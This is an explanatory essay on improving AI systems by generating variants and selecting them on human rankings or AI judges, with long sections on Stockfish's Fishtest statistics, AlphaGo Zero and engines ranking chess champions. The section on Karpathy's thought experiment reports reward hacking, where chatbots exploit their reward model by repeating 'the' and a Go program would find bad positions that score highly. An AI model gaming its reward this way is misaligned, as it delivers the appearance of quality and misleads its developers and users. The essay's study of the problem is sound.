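# Improving AI by generating variants and selecting on human rankings, and when an AI judge can take over

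## What a generate-and-select loop is

A generate-and-select loop improves an AI system by repeatedly making variants and selecting the better ones. Developers give several versions of the system the same prompts, people judge which answers are better, and developers use the winners to make the next set of versions. Selective breeding works on the same principle, and programmers of chess engines test new versions by playing them against old ones. Much of the training behind current chatbots is a more elaborate loop of this kind.

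An AI judge is any model that ranks or scores responses in a person's place. People are slow and expensive judges, so an obvious plan is to let them do the evaluating until an AI judge can do it reliably. The plan works only if the loop selects for what its developers want, and a loop can run for many rounds without anyone finding out whether it does.

### One round

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts two styles of answer to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early language model replies with one sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. A richer answer has headings and lists, tips for tonight and for every day, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

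Suppose a developer has four variants, or competing versions, of a model. They might be checkpoints saved at different points in training, separate training runs, or the same model under four prompt settings. Each variant writes a candidate response to the sleep question, and people called rankers put the four responses in order without knowing which variant wrote which. The developer repeats this with a few hundred other prompts and counts the results. She can then keep the variant that won most often and make new variants from it, or train the model to answer more like the winning responses. Either way, the next round starts from a changed model.

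*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a version of this loop for agents that learn by trial and error. It has four phases: collect samples of the agent's behaviour, ask a labeller which of two randomly chosen samples is better, fit a scoring function to the answers, and use that function to improve the agent. The labeller may be a person or a program. Switching from one to the other requires no other change to the procedure, so it is technically easy at any time, though it may be unwise.

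A loop can select single responses or whole variants. The simplest way to select a response is best-of-n, which draws n candidate responses to one prompt and keeps the one that a ranker or an AI judge puts first. This may give the user a better answer, but it doesn't change the model. Choosing a variant requires results from many prompts, because the better of two variants still often loses individual comparisons. The developer also gets all of the chosen variant's behavior, including its answers to prompts that nobody ranked. The same user comparisons can help select both responses and variants. Huyen's 2025 article for practitioners, *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of ChatGPT asking its users to compare two outputs side by side. The two may come from different models or from one model sampled twice, and developers can use the answers to rank models or to train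 them.

### Reliable rankings and valid rankings

True quality is how good a response is by the standard the developer cares about. For the sleep question, that might be whether people who follow the advice sleep better, and whether someone with a serious disorder ends up seeing a doctor. Rankers see only the text, not these outcomes, and they may well prefer the answer with the headings because it looks more thorough. Validity is how closely rankings follow true quality.

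Rankings are reliable if they come out the same when the same people, or others like them, repeat them. Rankings that change with every repetition cannot match true quality closely, so some reliability is necessary, but it is not enough because people can agree on a mistake.

Adding rankers reduces the effect of random errors, but it makes the result worse when a shared bias leads most rankers to the wrong answer. Suppose each ranker picks the better of two responses 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about 78% of the time, and larger panels do better still. But if the rankers share a preference, say for long answers, that lowers each one's accuracy to 40% on some class of prompts, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time on those prompts. A large panel is almost always wrong on them, and the consistency of its verdicts makes the bias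 look like a real finding.

Huyen cites a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding worked examples to the instructions raised the consistency of GPT-4 as a judge from 65% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge might only be repeating its errors. Huyen also points out that some questions should not be decided by preference. If a model offers "yes" and "no" as answers to whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, a preference for one answer is not evidence that it is correct. Likewise, a user who is shown two solutions to a mathematics problem would not have asked for help if she knew which was right.

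In a loop, the rankings also have to remain valid for responses that did not exist when the loop began. Selection favours whatever the rankers reward, and after some rounds the candidates may be of a kind that no one considered when writing the rankers' instructions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early case in which summarisation models trained on human preferences became essentially "smart copiers". Copied sentences are at least faithful to the article, so they might satisfy a developer who wanted accuracy, but not one who wanted the text condensed in fresh words. The rankings alone would not have shown whether the models were doing what the developer wanted.

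### From wins to scores

To compare many variants or responses, developers turn wins and losses into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

It is common to write each strength as an exponential, a = e^r and b = e^s, where r and s can be any numbers. The formula then becomes

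P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − s)),

so that only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction.

The Elo score, familiar from chess ratings, is the same model in other units. It takes strength to be 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's rating minus B's. Suppose variant A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with variant B. The odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and D is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.22, about 35 points. Small gaps add up. If each generation beats the one before it 55% of the time, the tenth new generation stands nearly 350 points above the starting model and should beat it in about 88% of comparisons.

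That forecast assumes that all items can be placed on a single line from weak to strong. The formula therefore can't represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which can arise when rankers give different weights to accuracy, brevity and warmth. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems fair. The formula's input is a game result when chess programs play each other but an opinion when people rank chatbots, so a chatbot's lead of 350 points means that rankers nearly always prefer it to the other. Whether the preferred chatbot is better is a question of validity, which can't be settled by calculations on the rankings.

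The same formula underlies the reward model, an AI judge that developers train on human rankings to score responses. This judge is typically a language model that outputs a single number, fitted so that the responses people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

### From breeding by eye to chatbots

People were selecting computer output by eye long before chatbots existed. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Blind Watchmaker* and an accompanying program that drew branching, insect-like figures he called biomorphs. Nine numbers, acting as genes, determined each figure's shape. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he describes a screen showing a parent surrounded by offspring whose genes differed slightly from the parent's. When the user clicked on one, it moved to the centre and a new brood appeared around it. Bullock (2006),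 in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, stresses that the computer generates all the variants, at random, and the person only selects among them.

Selection can only find variants that the generator is able to produce. The first version of Dawkins's program had nine genes and no way to draw a segmented body, so no amount of selecting would have produced a segmented animal. When he raised the number of genes to sixteen, adding segmentation and new kinds of symmetry, he could breed flowers and butterflies.

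Engineers took up the idea under the name interactive evolutionary computation. Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) surveyed about 250 papers and defined the field as evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function, the formula that normally scores each candidate. Researchers used it to fit hearing aids to the wearer's hearing and to blend coffee until professional tasters could not tell the mixture from a target blend. In one study, people lit a computer-generated scene either by hand or by choosing among candidates. Choosing helped people with little or no experience of lighting design but made no significant difference to experienced designers. The case for selection is most persuasive in tasks like this, because most people can tell good lighting from bad even if they don't know how to produce it.

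The field's most stubborn problem was that people get tired. Takagi put the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations, and *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) still described users as tiring after relatively few. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says users' criteria are also likely to change during a run, and counts this as an advantage because it lets people follow up unexpected discoveries. That may be true for an artist, but changing criteria can make it harder for a developer to tell whether the tenth generation is better than the first.

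Researchers tried several ways to reduce the user's work. One was to make each judgement easier, for instance by using five or seven rating levels instead of a hundred. Easier judgements carry less information, however, and *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) notes that merely clicking on the better candidates is simple for the user but may slow the search down. Another approach was to predict the user's ratings. One system rated 200 candidates by their distance from those the user had already judged, and showed the user only the best ten. Takagi described a weakness of this kind of prediction. A program that measures plain distance between two cartoon faces gives every feature equal weight, but the eyebrows and mouth affect a viewer's impression far more than the hair and nose do. In another system, built about 25 years ago, a person shone a light at a robot's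 sensors whenever it behaved badly. The program used these signals to build a model of the person's preferences, which then replaced the person as judge for the rest of the training.

Learning from human preferences, the line of work that led to chatbots, uses the same remedy. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. They wanted to train an agent whose behaviour people prefer while asking as few questions as possible, so they fitted a reward model to the answers and used it for the rest of the judgements. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022 and then ChatGPT. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, people rank a collection of responses, and developers train a reward model on the rankings, then train the language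 model to score well on it. So an AI judge trained on human rankings already does a good part of the evaluating in this kind of training.

### Who decides that the judge is reliable

Under the plan to have people evaluate until AI can judge reliably, an AI judge would replace the human rankers in some or all of the remaining decisions. Someone has to establish that the judge is reliable, and human rankings are usually the available standard. Agreement with those rankings is some evidence of reliability on items that people judge well. When people judge badly, agreement may only mean that the AI has learned their mistakes, and disagreement could mean either that it is correcting them or that it is making errors of its own.

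Developers most want help with the second sort of item. Huyen observes that most people can spot an error in a first-grader's sums, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. A fluent summary of a book is hard to check without reading the book. Using a stronger model as judge doesn't solve this for the strongest model, because no stronger model exists to judge it. Developers also still need another method to find out which model is strongest.

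This problem has partial solutions. Some tasks can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion, such as writing code that must pass tests or playing a game that has a score. Judging may also be easier than producing, as the lighting study suggests for amateurs. If so, people or weaker models could supervise systems more capable than themselves, though Huyen treats this as an open question. A substitute judge can also fall short even when it measures nearly the right thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained models to continue texts in a positive tone, some using people's preferences and others using scores from a program that had learned to recognise positive reviews. People preferred the continuations from the models trained on human preferences, although the program seemed to measure exactly the quality in question.

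Developers have to keep comparing an AI judge with people after the handover, so "until" should not be read as a single date after which the matter is settled. Any [test of an AI judge](#) uses responses from the variants that exist at the time. The judge's choices then shape later variants, whose responses may differ from anything in the test. Continuing the comparison means giving up part of the saving developers hoped for.

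## How chess and Go programs are improved by selection

In board games, the result of a game can replace the human rankings used for chatbots. The programmer has two versions of a program play each other and keeps the winner. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge which version plays better, but someone still has to decide how many games are enough and which positions they should start from.

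### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described a program that improved at checkers by playing against a copy of itself. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum. The sum had a fixed term for having more pieces and 16 other terms, each measuring some feature of the position. The program selected those 16 from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and adjusted their weights.

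He ran the program as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. To do this, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour and less to the others. It also occasionally swapped its least useful term for one from the reserve list.

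At the end of each game, a separate part of the program decided which player had done better. If Alpha had won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If not, Alpha received a black mark. After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel chose such a drastic step because small improvements can lead to settings where every small change makes play worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

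A single game is weak evidence. If the two players are equally strong and there are no draws, Alpha replaces Beta half the time by luck. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Samuel then made several changes, including a rule that Alpha had to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much more stable. It's unclear how much the stricter rule contributed, because of the other changes and because a programming error disabled the copying for part of the tests.

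Samuel's checkers program became a better-than-average player. Several years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel judged that a different way of scoring positions, combined with learning from book games, was much better than the weighted sum. The improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

### How a patch gets into Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that anyone can try to improve. Gary Linscott created its testing system, Fishtest, in early 2013, according to *Stockfish Progression*, an undated page by an enthusiast.

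Each variant begins as a patch, a change that a person makes to the program's code. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) describes a typical one. Stockfish keeps statistics on past moves while it searches for a move, and the patch cut one set of these to three quarters of its value at each new position. Even an expert would struggle to tell from the code whether this makes the program stronger.

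Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* ask developers to test each idea separately. The developer submits the patch to Fishtest, which tests it on volunteers' computers. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, each computer downloads the current version, the patched version and a book of chess openings, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. The server stops the test when the results are statistically clear. It also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

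In the first test, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game, plus 0.1 seconds per move. Patches that pass go on to a second test, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The fast games eliminate weak patches with little computation, and the slower games eliminate those that help only when the program has little time to think.

A patch that passes both tests goes to the project's maintainers, who may still refuse it. They expect a large benefit from any patch that adds much complexity. Games can test whether a patch wins more often but not whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code, so people still judge that. Developers who propose removing code need to show only that the program has not become noticeably weaker.

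### Why games come in pairs

Fishtest plays each opening twice, with the two versions swapping colours, and scores the two games as a pair. An opening that favours White therefore helps each version once.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins, and reports that this method requires substantially fewer games. It uses pairs because counting games separately can make the results look noisier than they are. For example, if an opening is so lopsided that White always wins, two equally strong versions that play it twice, swapping colors, will win one game each. Every pair will end level, so the pairs have no noise, but the results would look very noisy if the games were counted separately.

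The saving can be calculated from the results of a real patch. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1958* (2025) lists one that played 588,588 slow games, or 294,294 pairs. It lost both games in 281 pairs and won both in 297. It had a loss and a draw in 63,615 pairs, and a win and a draw in 65,023. The remaining 165,078 pairs were level. The variance of these pair scores is 44% of what it would be if all the games were independent, so a test that ignored the pairing would have needed about 2.3 times as many games.

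The same comparison gives an estimate of how biased the openings are. In this test, a typical opening raises one side's expected score by about 27 percentage points, from 50% to about 77%. That is more than 180 times the effect of a patch that adds one Elo point, so without the swap of colours, a small imbalance in which version got the better side could easily hide the patch's effect.

Pairing does not remove every bias that comes from the book. If a patch helps only in the kinds of positions the book produces, it has the same advantage in both games of a pair. Fishtest will then measure a real gain, but people who start from other openings may not get it. Samuel faced a small version of this problem, and in his first 14 games he made Beta go through the seven possible opening moves twice.

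### Stopping a match early

Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the patch as results come in. One hypothesis, H0, is that the patch gains nothing or very little. The other, H1, is that it gains a specified larger amount. The test tracks the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [ P(results so far, if H1 is true) / P(results so far, if H0 is true) ].

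The logarithm allows the evidence from successive pairs to be added up. The test ends at one of two bounds:

- pass if LLR reaches ln((1 − β)/α);
- fail if LLR falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

Here α is the chance of passing a patch when H0 is true, and β is the chance of failing one when H1 is true. With both at 5%, the bounds are plus and minus ln 19, or about 2.94. The match therefore stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

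These bounds account for the server checking the results repeatedly. A developer who watched an ordinary match and stopped it at the first impressive lead would accept many useless patches, because luck often produces such leads in a long match.

When there are many games, a good approximation is

LLR ≈ N × (s₁ − s₀)/σ² × (m − (s₀ + s₁)/2),

where N is the number of games, m is the patch's average score, and s₀ and s₁ are the expected scores under H0 and H1. The variance per game, σ², has to be estimated from the pairs. The evidence for the patch grows only while its average score is above the midpoint between the two hypotheses.

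Fishtest sets its hypotheses in normalised Elo, a unit that accounts for how much results vary from game to game, so the expected length of a test does not depend on the opening book or the number of draws. In the fast test of the April 2025 patch, the hypotheses were gains of zero and two normalised points, or zero and about 1.03 ordinary Elo points. The patch scored 50.21%, a lead of about 1.4 Elo, and passed after 98,016 games. The slow test was stricter, with hypotheses of about 0.24 and 1.18 Elo. The patch led by 0.85 Elo in this test, just above the midpoint of 0.71, so it needed six times as many games to pass. The formula gives an LLR of 2.95 for both tests, which matches the published record.

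With the same hypotheses and the same amount of noise, a patch that gains nothing would pass both tests about once in 1,700 attempts, while one that gains one Elo point at both speeds would pass about 81% of the time. The low rate of false passes matters because developers try thousands of ideas. The project also limits second chances. Developers may combine and test two small patches that narrowly failed, but no more than two.

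Testing one idea at a time can miss interactions between changes. The April 2025 patch restored a feature after its author found that two earlier simplifications were strongly correlated. Each simplification may have looked harmless alone while the two together made the program somewhat weaker.

### How many games one Elo point takes

By the Elo formula, a gain of one point raises the expected score from 50% to

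1 / (1 + 10^(−1/400)) = 50.14%.

Over 10,000 games, this adds about 14 points. If there are no draws, luck typically moves the total by about 50 points in either direction, so a match of that length gives very little evidence about whether such a patch helps.

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a gain of one Elo point from no gain at all, with a 5% risk of error each way. If she fixes the number of games in advance, she needs

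N = (2 × 1.645 × σ / 0.00144)².

Without draws, σ is 0.5 and N is about 1.3 million. Draws, pairing and early stopping reduce N. The later rows of the table use the draw rate and variance from the April 2025 fast test.

| Method | Games needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of games, no draws | 1,300,000 |
| Fixed number of games, 49% draws | 670,000 |
| The same, with games scored in pairs | 340,000 |
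| Pairs with the sequential test, on average | 170,000 |

The last figure is an average for patches that gain exactly zero or one point. Patches that gain something in between take longer, and clearly bad patches fail much sooner. Computers can play this many games, but people could hardly rank that many candidate responses for every small change to a chatbot.

### Tuning numbers by paired matches

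Much of a chess program's behaviour depends on numbers that nobody knows how to set exactly, such as the size of the bonus for some feature of a position. Testing every possible value as a separate patch would take far too long, so Fishtest tunes these numbers with an algorithm called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

For each number, the algorithm tries one value slightly above the current setting and one slightly below it. The two resulting versions play a pair of games, and the algorithm then applies the rule

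new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses),

where c is the distance to each trial value, r sets the size of the step, and wins and losses are those of the higher value. Suppose the current setting is 100, c is 10 and r is 0.02. Versions with 90 and 110 play two games, and if the higher value wins one and draws the other, the setting moves to 100.2. Both c and r shrink as the run continues, so the setting moves quickly at first and then settles.

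A single pair of games provides almost no evidence, but over thousands of small steps the numbers tend to move in the right direction. The algorithm can also shift many numbers at once and get some information about all of them from the same two games, though this makes their movement more random. The guidelines advise developers to abandon a run if the values have barely changed after a few thousand games. The tuned numbers then become a new patch, which goes through the usual tests.

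### What Stockfish has gained

Stockfish's blog presented the new testing framework as the main news of version 3. Since then, most major releases have brought gains of a few dozen Elo points. Version 6 was 50 points stronger than version 5, and version 7 was about 60 points stronger than version 6. Stockfish 11 gained 50 points on its predecessor and was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost a match two years earlier to AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind. Recent releases have kept up this pace. Version 16 gained up to 50 points on its predecessor, and versions 17 and 18 gained up to 46 each. The latest release, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points on version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates it to 5 September 2026.

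These figures are best cases, and they come from matches between Stockfish and its own earlier versions, so gains against other opponents may be smaller. The project measures overall progress in separate matches rather than simply adding up the gains from individual patches. In August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, these matches were 40,000 games long and played at slow time controls. If the noise is similar to that in the April 2025 slow test, a match of that length measures a gain to within about two Elo points.

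This progress took a very large number of games. The April 2025 patch alone took 686,604 games to test. *Stockfish Progression* gives old totals of over 900 developers and testers, ideas for more than 15,000 tests, and over 600 years of computing time. By version 16, Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores.

People supplied many of the variants, and game results decided which ones were stronger. The largest single improvement came with Stockfish 12, which won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11, mainly because it evaluated positions with a small neural network. Programmers had first used this method for shogi, or Japanese chess. Developers now train new networks and test them in the same way as other patches. For version 19, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, another chess program. Leela's network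 acts as an AI judge during training, but the new version still has to win games.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate and its removal

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, produced its own variants. It began with a neural network that played at random and had no human games to learn from. The network assigned a probability to each possible move and predicted who would win. A search used these outputs to examine likely continuations, and usually found better moves than the network chose alone.

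In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind's software trained a network on positions from the most recent 500,000 games to predict the winner and the moves the search had preferred. After every 1,000 training steps it saved a checkpoint, which played 400 games against the current best network. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it became the best network and produced the next batch of games.

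The researchers chose 55% to avoid selecting on noise. If the 400 games are independent, a checkpoint no stronger than the current best passes only about 2% of the time, but one that is 20 Elo points stronger passes just 18% of the time, and one that is 35 points stronger about half the time. This test would not work for Fishtest, because it would reject nearly every good patch. It worked for AlphaGo Zero because training continued whether or not a checkpoint passed, and another candidate soon followed. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

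DeepMind then dropped the matches between new and old networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero kept a single network, updated it continually, and always used the latest version to produce the next games, without selecting a best player. In AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, a match for every checkpoint would have come to about 1.2 million games, so dropping the matches saved some computing.

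Game results still guided the training. AlphaZero adjusted its network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, z is the actual result of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of that result. The second term shifts the network's move probabilities, p, towards π, the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. As in SPSA, each game contributes a small correction, and nobody has to decide whether any one update made the player stronger.

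AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that a program can reach this level without a gate, at least when the rules decide the result of every training game. It doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because AlphaZero also differed in other ways, for example by not using the symmetries of the Go board. With only 100 games, its true winning rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 70%.

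## Why selection worked in chess

Selection worked in chess because the rules determine who won, programs can play enough games for luck to average out, the opponent improves along with the player, and the programmer wants the program to win. Each of these four conditions can fail separately, and most are weaker or missing when people rank a chatbot's answers.

### The rules settle the result

A checkmate settles who won a chess game, whatever anyone thinks of the players. Testing code is almost as objective, because two developers who run the same tests on the same program get the same result. But people write the tests, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they didn't think of.

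Most written answers, unlike chess games, can't be judged by a fixed rule. A reply to a question with a known short answer can be marked right or wrong, but no rule decides which of two summaries is better.

Advice does have a result, such as whether a person sleeps better a month later, but that result arrives late and many other things affect it. Fishtest can replay an opening with the colours swapped, but a person can't repeat the same month with different advice to compare the results.

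### A game is cheap

A fast Fishtest game usually takes less than a minute, and volunteers' computers play thousands at once. A person might need three minutes to compare two long answers, and at that rate the 1.3 million comparisons needed to detect a gain of one Elo point would take 65,000 hours. Detecting a gain of ten points would take about 13,000 comparisons, or 650 hours, which a company could pay for. Human rankings can therefore be used to select fairly large improvements, but not the very small ones that Stockfish's developers accumulate.

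Comparing variants on the advice they give takes even more people and time if the developer measures the advice's results. Suppose 50% of people sleep better after following one variant's advice and 52% after following another's. To tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error each way, the developer would need about 13,500 people in each group and would have to wait a month.

Tests for code run in seconds, but rerunning a test on the same program usually gives the same result. To learn more, the developer needs new problems, each with its own tests. Repeating human rankings also does not correct biases that the rankers share.

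### The opponent improves with the player

A chess program that kept playing the same weak opponent would soon win nearly every game, making further improvement hard to measure. At a 99% winning rate, detecting a small gain in strength takes about 25 times as many games as it does between equal players. Playing against recent versions of itself keeps the program's winning rate near 50%, where each game gives the most information.

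A fixed set of coding problems is like an opponent that never improves. Once every variant solves all of them, their scores are all the same, and someone has to write harder problems.

With written answers and advice, the variants can compete with one another, so the opposition does improve, but the rankers don't. This doesn't matter in chess, because a checkmate between strong players is as easy to recognise as one between beginners. But the errors in a better essay may be harder to find than those in a worse one, so ranking can get harder with each generation.

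### Winning is the thing wanted

Someone who enters a program in a chess tournament wants it to win, with small exceptions. For example, the Stockfish maintainers are reluctant to accept complicated code for a tiny gain.

Developers who select code that passes tests also want it to be secure and readable, which the tests may not measure. The gap between what developers select for and what they want is wider for written answers, where an answer wins if a ranker likes it. The gap is probably widest for advice, because people may prefer advice that requires little of them to advice that would help.

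### A Go program trained on opinions

Karpathy (2024), an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, removes the first condition in a thought experiment in *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagines training AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of board positions and say which they prefer. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, developers train a reward model to imitate these judgements, which he calls a "vibe check". They then train the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.

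He expects this to go badly, partly because people's impressions of a position may be wrong. He thinks the more serious problem is that the program would soon find bad positions, unlike any that people had compared, that happened to get very high scores.

Such a program would probably still learn something, because competent players can often see that a group of stones is safe or that one side has more territory. If it learned these preferences, it should beat a beginner. It might even judge positions better than the average ranker, because the rankers' independent mistakes would partly cancel out.

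A program selected on human rankings would stop improving once further progress depended on distinctions that the rankers cannot make. If they favoured the better position only 51% of the time on some fine point, it would take about 27,000 comparisons on that point alone to distinguish their preference from chance, which is more than a quarter of Karpathy's budget.

The thought experiment largely leaves out search, which could raise this ceiling. A program that looks far enough ahead reaches captures and finished games, where it no longer depends on anyone's impression of the position. It can therefore play better than the people who taught it to evaluate positions.

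Karpathy says that chatbots show the same weakness as his imaginary Go program. After a few hundred or thousand training steps, they start to exploit the reward model, for example by answering many prompts with "the" over and over. Developers can add these failures to the reward model's training data, but the chatbots then find others. He still considers the method useful, because an average person who could not write a good poem about paperclips can pick a good one from several.

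Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward include summarising an article, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. Including the Java example seems too pessimistic, since a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In 2024 he thought nobody had convincingly trained a language model on actual results in an open-ended domain at scale. Reasoning models have advanced since then, but according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he does not seem to think the underlying problem has gone away.

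### Deep Blue's human advisers

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a program whose judgement came largely from people. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine scored a position by adding up the values of the features it recognised, such as a rook on an open file or a king without shelter. There were about 8,000 possible features, and the team set most of the values by hand.

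An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. A smaller version of that machine had also lost both its games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, which helped convince the team that he would make a good adviser. He worked full-time on testing and developing the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The team spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches on the evaluation function, increasing its features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Many of the new features addressed specific problems from the games against Kasparov and Benjamin.

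The team also used two automatic tools. One adjusted the values of selected features step by step and flagged any feature whose value never settled, on the theory that it needed more context to be useful. As a result, the team reworked the features for king safety, the mobility of pieces and rooks on files. The other tool used comparison training, a precursor of the reward model, which fits the values so that moves chosen by experts score above the moves they passed over. This tool showed that the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the rematch. Campbell and colleagues cite only "some evidence" that this improved the machine's play.

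Deep Blue also used expert opinion in the openings, but its search could override it. Deep Blue had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, and it gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen or that commentators had marked as good. The bonus was worth at most half a pawn. If the search found another move that was better by more than the bonus, Deep Blue played that move instead. But when one move's bonus far exceeded the others', Deep Blue could play it without searching.

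Deep Blue therefore differed from Karpathy's Go program in what happened after people gave their opinions. Its search examined over 100 million positions a second to work out where the experts' preferences led. A search that picks the highest score will also find positions that the evaluation overrates, as training against a reward model does. But a strong opponent punished these mistakes, and the team could see what had gone wrong.

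The results were very weak statistical evidence. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, the narrowest possible margin, and even two equally strong players who draw half their games would produce a winner in about 77% of six-game matches. The games were useful to the developers mainly because grandmasters could explain the losses, whereas Fishtest can accept a patch that nobody understands.

### Engines as judges of human moves

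Once chess programs, usually called engines, could beat the best players, they became the normal tool for judging players' moves after a game. They also became important in cheating disputes, where investigators check whether a player's moves match an engine's suspiciously well. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, says the cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match brought him back to chess research after 20 years away.

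That same year Guid and Bratko, in *Computers choose*, used a chess engine to rank the world champions, most of whom never played one another. The engine, Crafty, searched 12 half-moves ahead from positions in world championship matches. For each move, it compared its evaluation of the champion's choice with its evaluation of the move it rated best. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, ranked first because he had the smallest average loss in evaluation. Crafty was rated about 2620, well below several of the players it ranked.

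In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Riis (2006) objected that the method measures how much a player resembles Crafty. By definition, Crafty would have come first in its own ranking, ahead of engines that beat it easily. He also gave examples of moves that Crafty misjudged, such as a crushing bishop move Kasparov played against Nigel Short that may have been the only way to win. Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

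Riis did not think a stronger engine would solve the problem. With perfect play, every move that keeps a drawn position drawn is equally good. Against a human, the best of these moves is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, and which move that is depends on the opponent.

Guid and Bratko replied with a small model. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability q, there are n inferior moves, and all mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves. The engine then agrees with the player in a proportion

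p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

of positions. With q at 70% and n at 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are too low but the order is right, and the engine does not favour the third player, whose accuracy equals its own.

In the model, even a very bad engine ranks the players correctly as long as q is above 1/(n + 1), the accuracy of choosing a move at random, which is about 9% here. But this depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent, which Riis disputed. Suppose the third player finds the best move in the same positions as the engine, and otherwise errs at random. The engine then agrees with him 73% of the time and ranks him first, although he is the weakest of the three.

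So the reply showed that a weak judge can rank stronger players correctly, but not that Crafty had done so. Guid and Bratko later tested the ranking with real data in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, repeating the analysis with Crafty at every search depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz, whose scores stood out from the rest, kept their places at each depth. Guid and Bratko also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca came first in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

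Guid and Bratko then tried three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. These scored individual positions differently and gave different averages, but all of them put Capablanca ahead of Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz. The order of closely matched champions was less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 reversed the order. Bobby Fischer also did significantly better under Rybka 3. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style can affect the ranking to a limited extent.

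This makes it unlikely that Capablanca came first because of a quirk of Crafty's, but all four engines could share a bias. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that a quiet player who avoids complications is likely to score better by this measure than one who seeks them out to improve his chances of winning. Capablanca was a quiet player, and Guid and Bratko say his score should be interpreted in light of his simpler positions. They had devised a measure of complexity to correct for this, but considered the problem only partly solved.

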